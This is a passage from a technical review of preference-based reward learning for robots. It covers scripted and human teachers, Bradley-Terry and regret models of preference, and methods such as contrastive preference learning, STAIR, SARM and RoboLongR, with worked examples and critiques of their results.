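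| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the larger sum ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$) |
| Stochastic | Picks with the Bradley-Terry probability ($\beta = 1$) |
| Mistaken | Picks the larger sum, then flips 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither sum reaches a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the sums differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight ($\gamma = 0.9$) |

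According to the supplement, the equal teacher's threshold for a tie is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length. If the robot averages 30 points per segment, the teacher declares a tie when the two total rewards are less than 3 points apart. The threshold rises as the robot improves. The myopic teacher puts about 65% of its weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment. The mistaken teacher's error rate is 0 in the supplement but 0.1 in the main text. The 0 must be a misprint, since it would make the mistaken teacher identical to the perfect teacher.

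Lee and colleagues ran each setting ten times on each of four tasks. Two were walking tasks, one for a two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot, and used 50-step clips. In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole, and the clips were 25 steps long. For walking, they divided the robot's return by the return of a robot trained on the true reward. For the arm, they measured the success rate.

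PEBBLE and the modernised 2017 method both did fairly well with the perfect, equal and skipping teachers, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. Lee and colleagues show the size of the drops in performance only in graphs. The stochastic teacher's results are more surprising because this teacher answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so its labels do harm purely because they are noisy.

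Lee and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for wrong labels, which replaces each 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05 to keep the reward model from becoming too confident. This made little difference on the walker, with 500 comparisons from the mistaken teacher and five runs.

### Pairs that look alike

On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, the equal and skipping teachers produced better policies than the perfect teacher, even though they sometimes chose neither clip and the perfect teacher always chose the one with the larger total reward.

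The likely reason is the loss function. If two clips earn 30.0 and 30.1 points, the perfect teacher picks the second, and an untrained reward model gets the same gradient of 0.5 as it would if the clips had earned 10 and 30. The label therefore trains the model to exaggerate a trivial difference. A tie label trains it to predict equal sums for the two clips, which is nearly correct here. A person forced to choose between such clips would do more harm than the perfect teacher, because they would often pick the wrong one.

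Close pairs can still be informative as long as the teacher may call them equal. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs for the four-legged robot, with 2,000 comparisons from the equal teacher. Choosing the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about produced more ties than choosing at random, but also higher returns.

Later methods try to cope with bad labels or avoid them. *RIME* (2024), by Jie Cheng and colleagues, compares each label with the reward model's current prediction. It trains on labels that roughly agree with the prediction, ignores doubtful ones and flips those that strongly contradict it. RIME was considerably more robust than PEBBLE when scripted teachers made errors. The approach suits random errors, but when a label contradicts the model, the label may be right and the model wrong. The filter also cannot detect when people consistently judge by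 something other than summed reward.

*CLARIFY* (2025), by Ni Mu and colleagues, addresses pairs of segments that people can't tell apart. It learns a numerical representation in which clearly distinguishable segments lie far apart, then uses it to select clearer pairs for labelling. It did better than earlier methods when labels came from flawed scripted teachers and, in separate tests, from people. However, if a pair is so clear that everyone could have predicted the answer, the label adds little information. *SARA* (2025), by Sara Rajaram and colleagues, drops the Bradley-Terry model. It learns a shared representation of the preferred segments and rewards behaviour for resembling it, so a single wrong label has limited influence.

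### Two clips with no reward in them

People sometimes judge segments by something other than summed reward, but B-Pref's teachers never do. The clearest case is a sparse reward, which is zero until the task is complete. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that two segments that both miss the goal then have equal sums, even if one moves towards the goal and the other moves away.

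Suppose the robot gets 10 points when the glass, the last item, is in place, and nothing before that. Clips E and F both start with the glass at the same point, 40 cm from its place. Over 15 steps, the arm moves the glass 1 cm closer per step in E and 1 cm further away per step in F. Both partial returns are 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but people who know the task will nearly always choose E.

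The reward model never sees the true reward, so training simply looks for scores that fit the choices. If people choose E in 92% of such pairs, the two sums must differ by 2.4. Here are three scoring rules that achieve this:

| Learned score per step | E minus F | Hovering 5 cm away for 100 steps | Finishing from 5 cm away in 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 for each cm gained | 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
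| 0.01 × (50 − distance in cm) | 2.4 | 45 | 2.4 |
| −0.01 × distance in cm | 2.4 | −5 | −0.1 |

If the attempt ends as soon as the glass is in place, the second rule trains the robot to hold the glass just above the table for as long as it can. Under the other two rules, the robot earns more reward by finishing. The second and third rules differ only by a constant of 0.5 per step, which cancels in any comparison between clips of equal length, so the model can't learn which of the two to use from any number of such comparisons.

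Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* for any task whose attempts can vary in length. In their grid-world experiments, the standard model performed catastrophically without a workaround for the problem, with both scripted and human labels. They suggest that this problem partly explains why researchers often give every attempt a fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did. If the attempt continues after the glass is down, the second rule gives 0.50 for each further step, more than the 0.45 for hovering. Rescaling the scores to a mean of zero isn't enough when attempts can end early, because positions near the goal score above average and so remain positive.

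### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return if the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The regret of a segment and the resulting choice probability are

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \bigr], \qquad P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}.$$

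The term in brackets is zero for a best action and positive for any other. If chance plays no part in what an action does, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Bigr).$$

A segment therefore gets credit for where it ends as well as for the reward along the way. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while in the other it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward, because the scrape is the only thing penalized in either clip, but most people would probably prefer the second.

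For clips E and F, suppose future rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay and the arm moves at most 1 cm per step. At the start of either clip, the robot can finish in 40 steps at best, which is worth $10 \times 0.99^{40} = 6.69$. After clip E, it can still finish at step 40, so E's regret is 0. After clip F, it can finish at step 70 at the earliest, which is worth 4.95, so F's regret is 1.74. Under the model, the person then chooses E with probability 0.85.

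Hejna and colleagues say regret resolves the sparse-reward problem, but this depends on the discounting. If delay doesn't reduce the reward and time is unlimited, the robot can still collect its 10 points after carrying the glass the wrong way. Both clips then have zero regret, so the model again predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one.

Regret and partial return rank two segments the same way when both start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. The starting values cancel, and no reward remains after either segment ends. Two complete attempts that start from the same bare table roughly meet these conditions, so comparing whole attempts largely avoids this dispute, although each label must then cover 1,200 steps.

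### The human study

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a delivery task in a 10-by-10 grid. The van lost 1 or 2 points for each cell it moved, gained 1 for a coin, lost 1 for a roadblock, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them these values as amounts of money, let them drive the van, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

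On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer the person gave. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people's choices still depended on whether the van ended in a better position than it started in, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

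Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on portions of the human data. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policy usually performed slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, its policy did worse than moving the van at random.

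The people in this study knew the exact reward and could see the whole map. Somebody watching a robot arm has to guess what the best available motion is, and an unfamiliar robot may have better options than they realise. The regret model is also harder to fit, because $V^*$ changes whenever the candidate reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ from a prepared set of policies and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features.

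*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), by Marklund and Van Roy, drops the assumption that people know the best policy and models them as comparing bootstrapped returns, $\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ approximates the reward that will follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) applies a logistic function to the same quantity to get choice probabilities. This quantity does not subtract the value of the starting state, so a clip from late in the task can win because it started closer to the goal. If $V$ reflects a person's own expectations, two people who want the same thing can answer differently when only one of them expects the robot to recover from a bad position.

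### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that so many robots have learned well from a model based on partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Regret is a sum over steps, just like partial return. When the standard loss is applied to regret-based choices, the per-step function it recovers is the advantage,

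$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is the negative of one step's regret. The training algorithm then uses this function as if it were a reward.

Mistaking an exact advantage function for the reward does not change which policies are best. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy reaches the maximum total of 0 only by always taking a best action. Learning can even be easier, because each step's score shows at once whether the action was good. In 100 grid worlds, with rewards learned from 100,000 error-free scripted labels each, a standard algorithm learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one. A similar effect may help explain why agents trained on human labels did better on Enduro than agents trained on the game's own reward.

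But the learned function is never exact, and its constant is still arbitrary. Suppose that hovering with the glass for one step has a true advantage of −0.02, but every learned score is 0.05 too high. Hovering then earns 0.03 per step, and the robot can hover indefinitely. Knox and colleagues call a segment that returns to its starting state a loop. If the learned scores in any loop add up to a positive number, a policy that maximises the total will never finish. If every loop has a negative sum, the policy will finish even in tasks where it should continue.

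They checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, all with scripted regret labels. Each run compared a policy trained on the mistaken reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed equally in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the direction the loop sums predicted, and in the remaining two both policies were close to optimal.

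A partial remedy is to let segments continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each further step, which gives the comparisons a fixed reference point. In the experiments, this moved the best learned score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

### Learning a policy without a reward

Hejna and colleagues use the regret model to avoid learning a reward at all. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, with a weight $\alpha$. In that setting, the advantage of an action is the logarithm of its probability under the best policy, $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. They substitute this into the regret model and train the policy $\pi$ directly on the comparisons, with the loss

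$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S^+ - S^-)}}, \qquad S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $S^+$ belongs to the preferred segment and $S^-$ to the rejected one. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so training can't raise every score by the same amount. That removes the arbitrary constant which made hovering pay.

Their main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks with 64-step segments. A program generated the preference labels by estimating regret from a policy with 100% success. With one comparison per pair of segments, contrastive preference learning beat a standard method that learns a reward first on five of the six tasks when the robot received exact positions. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours and the standard method in 16.5. Because the labels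 followed the regret model by design, these results don't show whether people's choices follow it.

The tests with human labels used the running and hopping data of Kim and colleagues, with 100 labels for each "expert" data set and 500 for each "replay" data set:

| Data set | Reward learned with partial return | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
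| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The regret-based method, contrastive preference learning, did clearly better than the others on one data set and clearly worse on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the second data set do not follow regret, because a single person produced them with rules planned in advance. This is plausible, but it would mean that the right model depends on who gives the labels and how. The comparison also doesn't isolate the preference model, because contrastive preference learning trains its policy differently from the other two methods, which learn a reward and then use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

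### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge segments so that their answers would fit a given preference model. They again taught people the true reward of a grid-world delivery task. The 39 people who were shown each segment's partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return model better than those of a control group of 42. Another 43 people were shown each segment's regret, and their answers fitted the regret model better than the control group's. Showing people these values isn't possible in practice, because calculating them requires the reward that the labels are meant to reveal.

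Training people to calculate either partial return or regret also worked, with 10 people per group. But when they judged a different game, only the training in partial return had a detectable effect on their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Even so, the untrained group's answers in that experiment fitted the regret model better than the partial-return group's answers fitted the partial return model.

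The simplest change was to the wording of the question, with nine people per group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which showed "better decision-making" moved them towards regret, but too little to distinguish from chance. For the table-laying robot, the equivalent questions would be in which clip more went right and in which clip the robot acted more sensibly.

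The answers to the two questions differ most clearly when luck matters. A robot that grips a plate badly but happens not to drop it has made a poor decision with a good outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the question about decisions again in a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. They asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to both the reward along the path and where the vehicle ended up. Neither question significantly shifted people's choices towards the model it was meant to favour.

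Training people to judge segments by partial return made their answers fit the partial-return model much more closely, but the reward learned from those answers performed worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to identify a unique reward. Even labels that follow the model perfectly can't supply information that each segment's summed reward leaves out.

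### Which faults more labels can cure

More labels can largely make up for random errors. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers is flipped, the chance that the recorded answer favours segment 1 is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. For close pairs, this multiplies the information in a label by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so an experimenter needs about 1.6 times as many labels with 10% errors, about 2.8 times with 20%, and about 25 times with 40%. Even with unlimited labels, some distortion remains if the reward model ignores the errors. At a 10% error rate, it would fit a true difference of 1 as 0.78 and a true difference of 5 as 2.1. It would keep the order right but shrink large differences most, so a broken plate would seem less bad than it is when weighed against several small delays. Including the error rate in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, corrects this if the assumed rate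 is right.

When people guess between similar clips, their choices average out to a tie, which is correct if the clips are equally good. If the clips differ in something people couldn't see, such as a glass slipping behind the gripper, more labels only strengthen the false conclusion that they are equal, and a second camera would help more.

Giving extra weight to the end of a clip does limited harm when a program picks short segments at random, because any given kind of step will sometimes come early and sometimes late. The uneven weighting then has roughly the same effect as showing a shorter clip. When people compare whole attempts, the glass always comes last, so a judge who focuses on the end will give it too much weight however many attempts they watch.

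If people judge segments by something other than summed reward, more labels don't average out the difference but make the reward model fit whatever people are judging more closely. That can still be good enough, as it was in the delivery task with about 180 labels, because a function that measures progress or good decisions may lead to the same policy as the true reward. But comparing segments of equal length can't determine the constant that decides whether finishing the task gives more total reward than continuing. Determining it requires a change to the set-up, such as attempts of fixed length, segments that continue after the task is done, or a separate success label.

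## Comparing segments from different stages of a task

To put a plate on the table, a robot reaches for it, grips it and carries it over. Suppose a person compares a clip of the arm carrying the plate with a clip of the arm reaching for it by a direct path, and prefers the carrying clip. Training then raises the scores of the carrying steps and lowers those of the reaching steps. If the arm had reached by a roundabout path, the person would probably still have preferred the carrying clip, and training would have lowered the reaching scores by about as much, so neither preference shows which path is better.

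In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) use the term "stage misalignment" for comparisons between segments from different stages of a task. They expect that people may find it hard to weigh efficient movement against precise handling, which would make their answers ambiguous. They also expect even a clear answer to provide little information about how to act within either stage.

We can quantify the lost information with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the true scores add up to 4.0 over a clip of carrying, 1.0 over a clip of reaching directly and 0.2 over a clip of reaching by a detour.

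| Comparison | Chance that the person prefers the first | Information $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reach against detour | 0.69 | 0.214 |
| Carrying against direct reach | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Carrying against detour | 0.98 | 0.021 |

The difference between 0.95 and 0.98 shows that the direct reach is better, but detecting it takes a great many answers. Estimating the difference between the two reaches by comparing each with the carrying clip takes about 29 times as many labels as comparing them directly, for the same precision. If carrying scored 0.6, midway between the two reaches, it would take only 3.6 times as many. Most of the extra labels in this example are therefore needed because one stage is much more attractive than the other. If a person always preferred carrying, their cross-stage answers would contain no information about reaching.

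### Counting comparisons in a chain of stages

Luan and colleagues analyse a simplified task with $S$ stages in a fixed order and $A$ possible actions in each. The robot takes one action per stage and moves to the next stage whichever action it takes. Each combination of stage and action has its own reward, and a person comparing two combinations always picks the one with the higher reward. Luan and colleagues compare a learner that asks only about actions in the same stage with one that asks about any two combinations.

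For example, a task might have three stages, reaching, gripping and carrying, with four actions in each. The four actions in a stage can be ranked in 24 ways, so finding the right ranking takes $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6, bits per stage and 13.8 bits for all three. A good sorting method needs 14 same-stage comparisons on average, and 15 at worst, to rank the actions in every stage. The 12 combinations of stage and action form 66 pairs, only 18 of which lie within one stage, so a program that draws pairs at random gets a same-stage pair with probability 3/11.

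Proposition 2 of the paper is supposed to show that a learner using all pairs needs many more answers in the worst case, with an excess on the order of $SA\log(SA)$. The proof starts from the $(SA)!$ possible orders of all the combinations. The learner can stop once it knows the order within each stage, so the proof has to count how many complete orders agree with a given set of within-stage orders. Luan and colleagues put this number at $S!$, which is 6 in the example. But that covers only the orders in which the actions of each stage form an unbroken block. A good reach can rank between two carrying actions, and the correct number is

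$$\frac{(SA)!}{(A!)^S} = \frac{12!}{(4!)^3} = 34{,}650.$$

The learner would need $\log_2(12!/6)$, or 26.2, bits if there were 6 compatible orders, but with the correct count of 34,650 it needs 13.8, the same as the learner that queries only same-stage pairs. The two totals are equal for any number of stages and actions, because dividing $(SA)!$ by the correct count gives $(A!)^S$. A later line of the proof also replaces $(A!)^S$ with $e^S A!$, which makes the supposed gap larger.

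The corrected result is expected, because a learner that may compare any two combinations can always choose two from the same stage. Sorting all 12 combinations into one list would take at least 29 comparisons, about twice as many, but the robot in this chain doesn't need that list. It doesn't need the full order within a stage either, only the best of the four actions, which takes three comparisons to find, or nine for the three stages.

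Proposition 3 is more convincing because it is about how a program samples pairs. It assumes that one stage is so much more attractive than another that the labeler prefers every action in it, however clumsy, so cross-stage answers depend only on the stages. If the program draws pairs at random from a task with $S$ stages, only about one pair in $S$ gives any information about the actions. It therefore needs about $S$ times as many labels as it would if it compared only segments from the same stage.

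In the example, the order within each stage is certain only once the person has compared every action with the one ranked just below it in that stage, which makes nine pairs in total. Drawing pairs at random, with repeats allowed, covers all nine after an average of 51 draws from the 18 same-stage pairs, or 187 draws from all 66 pairs. But many methods don't draw at random. Some, as PEBBLE can, choose pairs on which several reward models disagree, and these should skip many cross-stage pairs once the models all predict the same answer.

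### Do people prefer later stages?

Proposition 3 depends on people favouring some stages of a task over others. Luan and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a window. They cut one-second segments, each 20 steps long, from recordings of a well-trained robot and paired them at random. They labelled the pairs themselves, choosing the segment that was more useful for achieving the task's goal or calling the two indistinguishable. They gave 20 answers per task and tended to prefer the segment that started later.

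This is weak evidence about people in general, because the labellers knew the hypothesis and gave few answers. The set-up also made the result likely. All the clips came from a competent robot, so the main visible difference between two of them was often how near the robot was to finishing, and the question drew attention to the goal. Still, the answers fit bootstrapped return, which favours late clips, better than they fit the regret model of Knox and colleagues. Under that model, two clips of near-perfect behaviour have almost no regret, so people should choose between them more or less at random.

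Luan and colleagues then used a simulation to measure how much such a preference harms learning. The simulated task was a chain of 101 stages with five actions each. Each action had a reward between 0 and 10, and each stage added a bonus between 0 and a maximum that the researchers varied. A scripted teacher answered 200 comparisons in each of 100 rounds. Learning from same-stage pairs produced higher returns than learning from random pairs, and Luan and colleagues expect this advantage to matter most when the stage bonus is large.

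This result is unsurprising. Of 20,000 random pairs, only about 160 compare different actions in the same stage, fewer than two per stage, while same-stage selection supplies about 16,000. The reward model was also a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination of stage and action, so it couldn't apply what it learned in one stage to another. A neural network might learn from the carrying clips that jerky movement is bad and apply this to reaching. The experiment also had 101 stages, whereas laying the table has eight on the finest count.

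### How STAIR finds segments from the same stage

A program must recognise stages before it can choose same-stage pairs. People could define the stages by hand, but they would disagree about where each one ends and would have to define new stages for every task. The step count is a poor substitute, because a clumsy policy early in training may still be reaching for the plate at step 80, when a better one has already put it down.

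STAIR, the method that Luan and colleagues propose, uses the time the current policy takes to get from one state to another. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the discounted probability that a robot starting in state $x$ will be in state $y$ later on. The distance from $x$ to $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = \ln \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy always gets from $x$ to $y$ in $k$ steps and the discount is 0.99 per step, the distance is about $0.01k$. States 10 steps apart have a distance of 0.10, and states 60 steps apart have a distance of 0.60. If the robot reaches $y$ only half the time, the distance grows by 0.69, as much as 69 extra steps would add. The distance between reaching and carrying is therefore large if the grip often fails, even if a successful grip takes only a moment.

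A neural network learns this distance from recordings without stage labels. It is trained to tell whether two states come from the same trajectory or from different ones. STAIR keeps updating the network as the policy changes. In an ablation, less frequent updates reduced performance.

To compare two segments, STAIR averages four distances, from the first and last states of one segment to the first and last states of the other. It scales this average to a number $D$ between 0 and 1, and scales the disagreement between several reward models to a number $U$ in the same range. It then asks for labels on the pairs with the highest value of

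$$(2 - D)(0.1 + U).$$

So STAIR favours same-stage pairs but doesn't require them. A pair from distant stages with $D = 1$ and $U = 0.5$ scores 0.6. A perfectly aligned pair with $D = 0$ and $U = 0.1$ scores 0.4, so the distant pair would go to the teacher first. Going from the lowest to the highest disagreement multiplies the score by 11, while going from the worst to the best alignment only doubles it.

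The authors also checked the selected pairs by eye, watching two-second clips in shuffled order without knowing which method had chosen them. For each task, they gave 50 answers on whether the two clips showed the same stage. They judged that more of STAIR's pairs than PEBBLE's did. In one pair that PEBBLE selected, the window was already closed in one clip while the arm was still closing it in the other. STAIR's pair showed two different ways of closing the window.

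### The door-opening results

The main experiments used a perfect scripted teacher. On the door-opening task, Luan and colleagues varied the number of labels and ran each setting five times. The table gives the average success rate, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Labels | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% (23) | 20% (18) |
| 2,000 | 78% (12) | 29% (17) |
| 5,000 | 100% (0) | 86% (13) |
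| 10,000 | 99.9% (0.1) | 93% (7) |

PEBBLE was a fair baseline, since it chose its pairs by disagreement rather than at random and STAIR shares the rest of its training loop. STAIR did better with 5,000 labels than PEBBLE with 10,000, and with 2,000 it came within 8 points of PEBBLE with 5,000. Needing roughly half as many labels is useful, but the reduction is small compared with what the random-sampling argument would imply for a task with many stages. PEBBLE's results also show that comparisons chosen without regard to stage can eventually teach a robot to open a door almost every time.

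With five runs per setting, differences of a few points mean little. In a separate test, Luan and colleagues had the teacher get 10% of its answers wrong. With 5,000 labels, PEBBLE reached 91% with this teacher and 86% with a perfect one, a difference probably due to chance. STAIR stayed at 99.9%. On a harder task, sweeping a block into a hole with 10,000 labels, the errors cut STAIR's success from 91% to 49%, while PEBBLE reached 30% with the same faulty teacher. Choosing pairs from the same stage evidently doesn't remove the need for accurate answers.

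Comparing movement with handling is no harder for the scripted teacher than comparing segments from the same stage, so easier comparisons can't explain the gain. If people answer same-stage questions more reliably, the benefit could be larger than the table shows, but none of these experiments used human labels to train a robot.

"Same stage" is also a loose term. A trained robot finishes these tasks within about 100 steps, and the main experiments used 50-step segments, so one segment can cover half of a successful attempt and include both grasping the handle and pulling it.

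STAIR also beat PEBBLE on simulated walking and running, which have no obvious stages to align. Luan and colleagues suggest that its distance measure creates a kind of curriculum. While a four-legged robot still falls often, states before and after a fall are close together by this measure, so the teacher compares them and the robot learns to stay upright. Once it rarely falls, the comparisons shift towards different ways of moving. If this is right, part of the gain on door-opening may come from comparing behaviour within the current policy's reach rather than from stage alignment.

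### Do cross-stage comparisons teach progress?

An obvious objection to avoiding cross-stage pairs is that a label favoring carrying over reaching teaches the robot that carrying is worth getting to, even if it may not teach the robot how to reach. A robot that reaches well still fails the task if it never grips the plate.

This benefit can't appear in the chain that Luan and colleagues analyse. The robot in that chain moves to the next stage whatever it does, so every policy passes through every stage once and collects the same stage bonuses. Knowing which stages are better therefore can't improve a policy there. A real robot can stay in a stage forever, and it will do so if that earns more reward.

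Same-stage comparisons alone can't prevent this. Adding a constant to the scores of all the steps in one stage changes no prediction about pairs within that stage. Suppose the reward model has learned the following scores, all of them in the right order within their stage:

| Stage | Good step | Poor step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gripping | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A robot that repeatedly moves towards the plate and backs away will average 0.4 per step, twice the reward it would get by gripping well. Preventing this requires a comparison between reaching and gripping that raises the second row above the first. Without one, the offset between the rows is arbitrary, like the constant in the choice between hovering and finishing, except that every stage now has its own constant.

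STAIR probably avoids the problem because it favours same-stage pairs without requiring them, and because its long segments often cross from one stage into the next. If two clips both start with reaching and only one ends with the plate in the gripper, preferring that clip gives credit for moving to the next stage.

When training reward models for language models, people normally compare two responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. The advantage shrank when responses were more varied. For a robot, this would suggest that same-stage pairs are a poor choice when the policy reaches for the plate in almost the same way every time. But the parallel is loose, because a language model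 doesn't have to finish one prompt to get to the next.

Information about progress is valuable, but it takes few comparisons to collect. Putting eight stages in order takes at most 16 well-chosen comparisons, while random sampling would use most of a set of thousands to compare segments from different stages. If recordings of successful attempts exist, the order of their frames already contains this information. *Rank2Reward* (2024) applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of video frames from a demonstration and treats the later frame as the preferred one. It uses the resulting score as a reward for reinforcement learning, without any human comparisons. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from the time between frames instead, and reports better results than with the benchmark's hand-written rewards. It has difficulty with tasks that involve frequent back-and-forth motion, where a later frame can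 look just like an earlier one.

### Rewards built from stages and progress

Time is an imperfect measure of progress even without such repetition. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts. Some demonstrators needed many more motions than others to flatten the shirt. If progress is measured as the fraction of the recording that has passed, a flattened shirt can count as 20% done in one demonstration and 80% in another.

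They therefore had annotators mark where each subtask began and ended. The progress label for a frame in stage $k$ is

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t,$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average share of the recording that stage $k$ takes up, $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of those shares for the earlier stages, and $\tau_t$ runs from 0 to 1 within the stage. If reaching usually takes 20% of the time, gripping 10% and carrying 70%, a robot halfway through gripping has a progress of 0.25, however long it took to get there. SARM uses one network to recognise the stage and another to estimate the progress within it.

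Chen, Yu and colleagues used the result to weight the demonstrated actions that the robot learns to imitate. Actions that raise the predicted progress get more weight, and actions that lower it get none. They tested each policy in 12 trials starting from a flat shirt and 12 starting from a crumpled one.

| Training method | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all demonstrations equally | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
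| Imitating only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighting by ReWiND's progress estimate | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighting by SARM's progress estimate | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

ReWiND measures progress by position in the recording, so the last two rows come closest to testing the value of stage labels. With 12 trials each, either gap alone could be luck, but both are in the same direction. The models' progress estimates differed more clearly. The researchers tested whether each model could sort 36 recorded robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right and ReWiND 27. A model called VLC, which learns by ranking frames in order, recognised all 12 successes but misjudged all 24 other attempts. Its training had made it far too optimistic, which is a risk when a model learns only to rank later frames higher.

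The successor, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), replaces the stages of one task with 21 basic actions that recur across many tasks, such as pouring and pulling, so one model covers ten tasks. Removing the part that recognises the current action raised the squared error of the model's progress estimates from 0.020 to 0.034. When SARM2 was used as a reward for reinforcement learning on real robots, success rose from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard.

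This work supports the objection's premise that a robot benefits from knowing how far along it is in a task. It also shows that marking a few boundaries per demonstration can provide this information more directly than asking whether a carrying segment is better than a reaching segment. However, none of it compares progress rewards with human preference labels, so it doesn't show which is the better use of annotators' time.

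### When apparent progress misleads

Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it. A clip of the drawer closing looks like the end of the task, so a person who favours later stages will prefer it to a clip of the object going in. But if the drawer is empty, the robot has skipped the main step. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoboLongR* that a later-looking state doesn't show that the robot has completed the earlier steps. A reward based on the current image alone can't distinguish a closed drawer that holds the object from an empty one.

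RoboLongR therefore uses a reward model that keeps a memory of the attempt so far. The model is trained to recognize the order of steps using successful demonstrations in which two segments have been swapped, so that, for example, the drawer opens and closes before the object is put in. Progress is labeled as zero from the first displaced step onwards. On held-out recordings, RoboLongR's model gave the original a higher average score than the reordered version in 90% of pairs. ReWiND's model did so in 55%, barely better than guessing.

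The researchers then trained policies on 18 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. Each policy first imitated 20 demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over three runs with 50 trials per task.

| Reward used after imitation | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Success label only | 6.8% |
| Stage-based progress, with a penalty for going backwards | 20.1% |
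| ReWiND | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR without swapped segments | 24.3% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% |

Simple progress rewards gave a large improvement over imitation, while the success label alone gave none. Teaching the model about order added another 7.5 points. RoboLongR beat ReWiND by 14.2 points on tasks with strict prerequisites, such as putting an item in a drawer, and by 4.2 points on tasks with a more flexible order, such as setting a table. Imitation alone and the success label each failed in all 150 of their table-setting trials. On four real-robot tasks, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10. On the drawer task, one of the four, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2.

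Swapping segments causes problems when several orders are valid. A robot may put the fork down before or after the knife, but a model trained on shuffled demonstrations can learn to penalise a valid order that is missing from the original demonstrations. It can also penalise a robot that closes the drawer too early and then corrects the mistake.

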